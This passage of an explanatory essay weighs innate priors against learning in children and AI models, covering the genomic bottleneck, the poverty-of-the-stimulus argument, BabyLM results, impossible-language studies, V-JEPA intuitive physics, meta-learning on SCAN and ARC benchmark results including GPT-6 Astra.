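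But the genome limits what evolution can pass on, and Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and takes 2 bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, could hold its complete wiring list. The worm's 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses need fewer than 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

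A human therefore can't be born with detailed knowledge stored synapse by synapse, the way a trained network stores it in its weights. A genome can instead hold short rules that apply many times over, such as which types of cell connect, how connections change with experience, and what a newborn looks at. In 2024 Zador's group compressed the weights of several standard networks by orders of magnitude and found that the restored networks could come close to full performance without further training. So 750 megabytes leave plenty of room for a compact expectation that objects are solid and lasting.

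Evolution also can't have made up for the text children don't get by storing a similar amount of information in the genome, because 20 trillion tokens take up about 100,000 times as much space as a genome. If inherited priors explain the gap, they do so because they are well chosen, like the two numbers in a Beta(80,20) prior.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

Linguists have a more specific reason than the word count for thinking that grammar is partly innate. In his *poverty of the stimulus* argument, Noam Chomsky argues that the sentences children hear fit many possible grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. For example, to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second *is* to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only short questions such as "Is the man happy?" could just as well conclude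 that the first *is* moves, which would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by one count, and 0.22% by Yang and colleagues' own count. Children still follow the right rule consistently by about age four and a half.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone, even in principle. The fluency of large models seriously challenges this claim. The second is that the examples an actual child gets are not enough without innate knowledge. A model trained on trillions of words is poor evidence against this second claim.

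In 2022, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman described how a model could provide evidence against the second claim. Suppose a nativist says that a learner without innate grammar would need to hear a certain kind of sentence to master some construction, and that children never hear it. Researchers can delete every such sentence from the training text and train a model on the rest, which is called *ablation*. If even one model still masters the construction, the deleted sentences weren't necessary. A failure is harder to interpret, because that particular model may just learn badly.

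A model's success is evidence about how children learn only if the model has no advantage that they lack, such as more text or a preference for the right grammar hidden in its design. Succeeding without sight or conversation strengthens the case against nativism. A hidden preference is harder to rule out than extra text, because engineers designed attention for language, and it is good at linking words that are far apart. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites tests from 2020 in which several kinds of neural network showed no preference for hierarchical rules like the one for forming questions.

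Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied an odd English construction, "a beautiful five days", which puts *a* before a plural noun. They trained transformers on a 100-million-word collection of text, and on a copy without the 2,448 examples of the construction they could detect. To pass a test item, a model had to rate the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The models passed about 70% of the items after training on the full collection and 47% after training without the detected examples. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. Ranking the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%.

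The models seem to have learned the construction from more common, related ones. When Misra and Mahowald also removed sentences like "a few days is all we need", which treat a plural amount as singular, the models rated the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Other models were trained on a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days", in place of the real one, but they passed only 37% of the items on the scrambled order.

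This is good evidence that a general learner can master a rare construction without direct examples. Whether it could do so with a child's resources is less clear. The collection has twice as many words as our ten-year-old has heard, and the models went through it up to 20 times, processing as many as 2 billion words in total.

### The newest BabyLM results

The most common grammar test in the BabyLM Challenge, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. PoSH-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built, uses the same method to test four phenomena that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, including the rule for forming questions. Random guessing scores about 50% on both tests.

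| Test | Training text | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 10 million words | 81% | GPT-BERT |
| BLiMP | 100 million words | 86% | GPT-BERT |
| PoSH-Bench | 10 million words | 65% | GPT-2 |

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) collected these scores in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and took about 90% as the human level on BLiMP. On questions, models trained on 10 to 50 million words scored barely above chance. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and no entry in the 100-million-word text track beat it on the language tasks in 2025.

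*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best scores posted by early May on each language's version of BLiMP, a grammar test, were 80.75% for English after training on about 100 million words, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese after 50 million. The shortfall therefore isn't limited to English. Small models do even worse on world knowledge than on grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top score of 59.54% on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, in the 100-million-word track.

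Even in these results, the models get some help that children don't. They may train on the same text ten times. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model wrote, so GPT-BERT probably picked up some of what that model had learned from its own enormous training set.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They also note that models do about equally well on BLiMP whether they are trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia text, which suggests to them that models and children learn in different ways.

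Yang and colleagues then built priors into their models, two specific to language and one general. All three improved grammar overall, but none consistently helped with the phenomena in PoSH-Bench. Children learn these rules from less evidence than the models do, which suggests that they have some useful prior, but the priors researchers have tried so far aren't the right ones.

### Innate grammar and impossible languages

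The psychologist Steven Piantadosi draws a much bolder conclusion from the large models. He argues that, because they make so few grammatical errors, they are the best theory of language anyone has, and that linguists should give up both innate grammar and the sharp division between grammar and meaning. If people don't have the abstract rules that Chomsky's followers attribute to them, nobody needs to explain how children learn those rules.

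Chomskyans answer that grammar is what speakers know, and that correct sentences are only evidence of that knowledge. Two systems could produce the same sentences by different rules. The training text reflects people's beliefs, intentions and slips as well as their grammar, so the most compact summary of it may not contain a grammar as linguists understand the term. Piantadosi would also have to explain the facts that led linguists to posit the rules, such as why English speakers reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

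Another reply, from Andrea Moro and colleagues, is that linguistics has to explain why people can't naturally learn certain languages, such as ones whose rules depend on counting words. They argue that a model that learns these languages as easily as real ones isn't a model of the human capacity for language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, for example with the word order reversed. The models learned all the altered versions less well than English. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues applied the same method to more languages and alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the altered version as easily as the real one. The evidence that these models have trouble with the same languages people do is therefore shaky.

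Humans may not be a reliable standard of comparison here either. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

There is also a tension in the empiricists' position. To be informative about people, a model should learn human languages more easily than impossible ones, but to refute nativism it should have no innate bias towards human grammar. Both can hold only if a more general bias makes human languages easier to learn. Futrell and Mahowald think one does. They point to a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together, and a bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Such biases help with many tasks besides language.

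They add that language models widen the range of biases a child might have, and are no argument against innate biases as such. Many linguists expected hard limits on the possible grammars, which would give every grammar outside those limits a probability of zero. Large networks have softer preferences that enough data can override, like Beta(50,50) in the coin example. Such preferences could still be innate and even specific to language. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. It gives up the claim that only a detailed innate grammar could make language learnable, and leaves open which biases children actually have.

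### Objects and physics

Spelke doesn't count grammar as core knowledge, so her case rests on other evidence, such as how infants react to objects. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind the screen, which either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although it was the movement they had just grown bored with. The researchers concluded that infants expect a hidden object to go on existing and to block other objects. Critics have suggested that the infants looked longer because they prefer more movement. Even if the researchers were right, the infants may have learned what to expect of objects during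 their first five months.

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and one of Lake's co-authors, argues that brains, unlike current AI, are built from the start to construct *world models*, which internally predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Mice can do this without language, and he thinks it explains how animals learn so much from so little. Systems that start with only pattern prediction may therefore be very good at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones.

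Tenenbaum's best example is a program that judges whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and runs it forward in an approximate physics simulator, like those in video games. The program matches people's judgments closely without any training on towers. It can also predict whether more red or yellow blocks will fall if someone bumps the table. He contrasts it with models that could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to judge stability. The study of those models appeared in January 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. He admits that scientists wrote at least part of the code for such programs, and that nobody knows how anything equivalent gets into a child's head.

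LeCun agrees with Tenenbaum that intelligence needs world models, but he wants machines to learn them from video. Predicting the next word is manageable because a model can give a probability to each word in a fixed vocabulary. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a film, and most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder, which turns the video into an abstract representation, together with a predictor, which fills in missing parts of that representation instead of the pixels. The encoder can then drop whatever is unpredictable. Designers have to keep it from dropping everything, because a constant output would be perfectly predictable but useless.

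In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues tested a video model of this kind, V-JEPA, much as psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one not, and measured its surprise as the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it then computed from the clip. V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where chance is 50%. Models that predict pixels and language models that can process video were closer to chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

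V-JEPA's lower scores limit that conclusion. It did well on whether objects persist and keep their shape, but had trouble with collisions and with InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. Solidity is part of Spelke's account of core knowledge. On IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released in June 2025, most models performed at about chance, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA also learned from videos made by people, who had already chosen what was worth filming.

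Still, a version trained on only a week of unique video did better than chance. A five-month-old has been awake for more than a thousand hours, so the infants in the drawbridge experiment had time to learn that hidden objects persist and may not have been born expecting it.

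## Whether training can supply the missing priors

If a network can learn from video that objects persist, training might also supply other things that nativists want built in. Nativists have most doubted that networks can learn to combine familiar parts by rule. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*: anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. A system of symbols has this property built in, because one rule can put any noun in either place. A neural network might handle the first sentence but not the second, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks were poor models of the mind.

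*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates, for current AI, the argument that nothing in a network's architecture makes it behave systematically, and that it does so only with added assumptions. That is probably true of an untrained transformer, but it leaves open whether training can add what the architecture lacks.

### One word in new combinations

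*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were the standard design for language before transformers. After training on a random 80% of the 20,910 possible commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then changed the training set so that "jump" appeared only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in all their combinations. The best network correctly translated 1.2% of the new commands containing "jump". Accuracy rose to 88% once the training set included 32 combinations with "jump". The networks could therefore generalize, but they needed many examples of something most people would get from one.

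Transformers trained in the ordinary way also fail this test, with an error rate of 99.27%. That figure comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, who then solved the problem with *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks so that the learner acquires priors that speed up learning the next one. They left the transformer's design alone and changed what it practised:

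1. A program makes up a small language, with four words for colours and three words for operations on them.
2. It writes up to 14 study examples in this language and up to 10 queries, which are new phrases to translate.
3. The transformer receives the study examples together with a query and produces a row of colours.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights according to the errors, and the next episode brings a different language.

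The network trained on 100,000 such languages, going through them several times. Because "dax" might mean red in one episode and something else in the next, memorizing its meaning was useless, so the network had to work out each language from its examples. For the final test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and used a language they had kept out of training. They also tested 25 people on the same language.

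| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | Red, green, blue | dax → red |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | Alternate the colours on either side | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | Swap the results on either side | dax kiki lug → blue red |

To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one translates the part before "kiki" (green red green) and the part after it (blue), then swaps them to get blue green red green. People answered 80.7% of the queries correctly and the transformer 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the study examples, people got 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%. The transformer also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put human-like mistakes into its training targets at about the rate people made them.

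A simpler form of the method cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the same network got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in training. A symbolic rule for "twice" or "and" would cover both cases. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks the network has practised, so the network learned a prior for one family of problems.

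### Distilling a prior into a network

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) starts from the prior in a Bayesian program that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had built. The program learns artificial languages, which are sets of strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. It describes each language with a few building blocks, such as "one or more copies of", and favours languages with short descriptions. It can often find the right language from ten strings or fewer, but it is far too slow to learn English.

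McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to transfer this preference to a network. They drew random languages from a prior like Yang and Piantadosi's. In each round, they copied the network, trained the copy on some strings from one language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the network's starting weights let it learn most such languages quickly.

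A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program. The distilled network needed about as many as the program, and it learned a language in at most five minutes, while the program could take seven days. When McCoy and Griffiths left the "one or more copies" block out of the prior, the network got worse at the languages that need it, which suggests that it had acquired the intended bias. The benefit almost disappeared on 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, where perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, fell only from 19.75 to 19.66. The method also worked less well with transformers than with the older recurrent design that McCoy and Griffiths mainly used.

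Two later studies dispute the earlier account of what the network learned. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. That would be surprising if the network were learning a preference for simple languages. They think it learns useful mechanisms instead, such as a way of counting.

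In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested the distilled network's ability to count. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network ended strings in the right place up to 38 As and failed on all longer ones, whereas the Bayesian program had found the rule that works for any number. The network's predictions for unseen strings also got worse with longer training. Further training can reduce the advantage of favourable starting weights, whereas a prior in Bayes' rule stays fixed throughout learning.

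This is a learned prior because it makes some generalizations easier to reach than others, though Well and colleagues are right that it isn't a Bayesian prior in the strict sense. Going from 16 to 38 is real generalization. But in both this experiment and Lake and Baroni's, people wrote the program that generated the practice languages, so a nativist could fairly say that they built the structure into the training tasks instead of the network.

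### What pretraining on text adds

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, gives a network very different inductive biases from those of an untrained one. A pretrained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They regard this as a form of meta-learning, even though nobody designs the training text to teach a model how to learn. Lake's involvement is notable because he also co-wrote the SCAN paper. He and his coauthors think that success at combining ideas and learning quickly can no longer count as evidence that the mind works with symbols, because networks do these things too.

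There is good evidence that pretrained models can reason about relations they have never seen. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models two kinds of ranking problem in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. One kind used familiar orderings, such as countries by population for the models. The other used new facts, such as "Leo is taller than Max" and "Max is taller than Owen". With familiar items, both people and models did better when the two items were far apart in the ranking, as if they were comparing positions on a remembered scale. With new facts, they did worse at greater distances, as expected if they had to link the facts one by one. The reversal appeared in 15 of 18 language models, none of which the researchers had trained on the task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for designers to build in biases suited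 to this kind of slow, deliberate reasoning.

One objection is that human symbols put these biases into the data. Griffiths and colleagues concede much of this. They say that modern networks show human-like abilities only after training on language, code and mathematics, and they count all three as products of symbolic systems. So a machine may not need such priors built in if it can learn from people who have them.

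### A test that allows for priors

Skill alone is weak evidence of how well a system learns, because a programmer can write the skill in or a company can produce it by training on more data. For this reason, François Chollet, then at Google, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system "turns experience and priors into skill at previously unknown tasks". Under this definition, two systems with equal skill can differ in intelligence if one started with more knowledge or had more practice.

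Chollet's puzzle collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to hold priors constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the test-taker must apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule is different in every puzzle. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, because those would favour whoever had read more. They assume only core knowledge, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes as concepts like objectness, basic topology and simple arithmetic that all people acquire very early, typically before the age of four. Chollet's original paper called these priors innate. The test works whether they are innate or learned, and its public training puzzles expose test-takers to all of them, so a machine can learn them.

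ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. AI scores rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

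The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and working procedure. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves their internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score on the standard harness. The adapter adds memory, which Buckner would count as a general faculty, and has no built-in knowledge of the games.

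ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also looked at Astra's notes, in which the model had turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track play. One note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the level and a hub's orientation.

### Three readings of the result

For advocates of scaling, Astra is the latest success of their approach. A large general model mastered games designed to need core knowledge, and there is no sign that anyone programmed that knowledge in. But scaling means keeping the design much the same, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that little is known about how the system works. Without details of the architecture and training, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra is a standard transformer, or how much of the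 jump from 7.8% to 62.7% came from size, design changes or practice on similar games.

Marcus has campaigned for almost a decade for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. He found the notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because in them an OpenAI model had written down a symbolic world model. He has a good case that symbols are useful, but in his 2018 list of innate machinery he went further and asked designers to build in structured representations and operations over variables. If Astra learned to write its shorthand in training, that supports Marcus's view that intelligence needs symbols, but also his opponents' view that a system can learn to use them without having them built in. He grants that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

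In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) makes a similar argument about mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Marcus attributes much of the success to three things besides the network: months of guidance from Alpöge, the proof-checking system Lean, and Lean's library mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years.

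The guidance matters less than Marcus suggests, because a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved another famous open problem in one attempt in May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Lean and mathlib are also external tools, not priors inside the network. Lean can reject a faulty step but doesn't choose the next one, and mathlib is a library of earlier results, which mathematicians also build on. Marcus is more convincing when he says that medicine and business have nothing like Lean. Sutton made much the same point when he called mathematics a special case.

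Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether models solve such puzzles with the abstractions the designers intended. A rule about the positions of coloured squares may fit the examples as well as a rule about objects, much as several rules fitted the six cases in the three-bit problem. In 2025 she and her colleagues had models state their rules for simple ARC-style puzzles. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text, but they gave the intended rule less often than people did. Those models are much weaker than Astra, whose notes refer to parts of the game and how they work. A model that relied on accidental patterns would also be unlikely to finish in fewer moves than most human testers. Still, notes are an incomplete record of how a model chooses its moves, and in the near-perfect runs the adapter preserved the reasoning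 in a form that outsiders can't read.

### Building core knowledge in by hand

AlexNot, a program from December 2026, takes the opposite approach to Astra and has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge, as Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, it scored 13.33% at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the top three scores of 2025, at less than a 5,000th of the cost, but the programs with those scores were tested on a different, private set of puzzles.

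With the priors, the search clearly needs much less computation, just as the good prior meant fewer tosses in the coin example, but most of the puzzles remain unsolved. Case and Danger got a better result, 31.53% in the ARC contest on the website Kaggle, by combining AlexNot with the neural network that had won the year before, and they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Neither result shows what core knowledge would add to a model as strong as Astra, because nobody has published that comparison.

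### How general the models are

A computer can check answers in games and proofs, but not in much ordinary work. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, though he made this guess on the day of the release and called it very tentative. Constantin reports that ARC Prize isn't calling Astra a general intelligence. Case and Danger say Chollet's puzzles were only meant to detect the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently.
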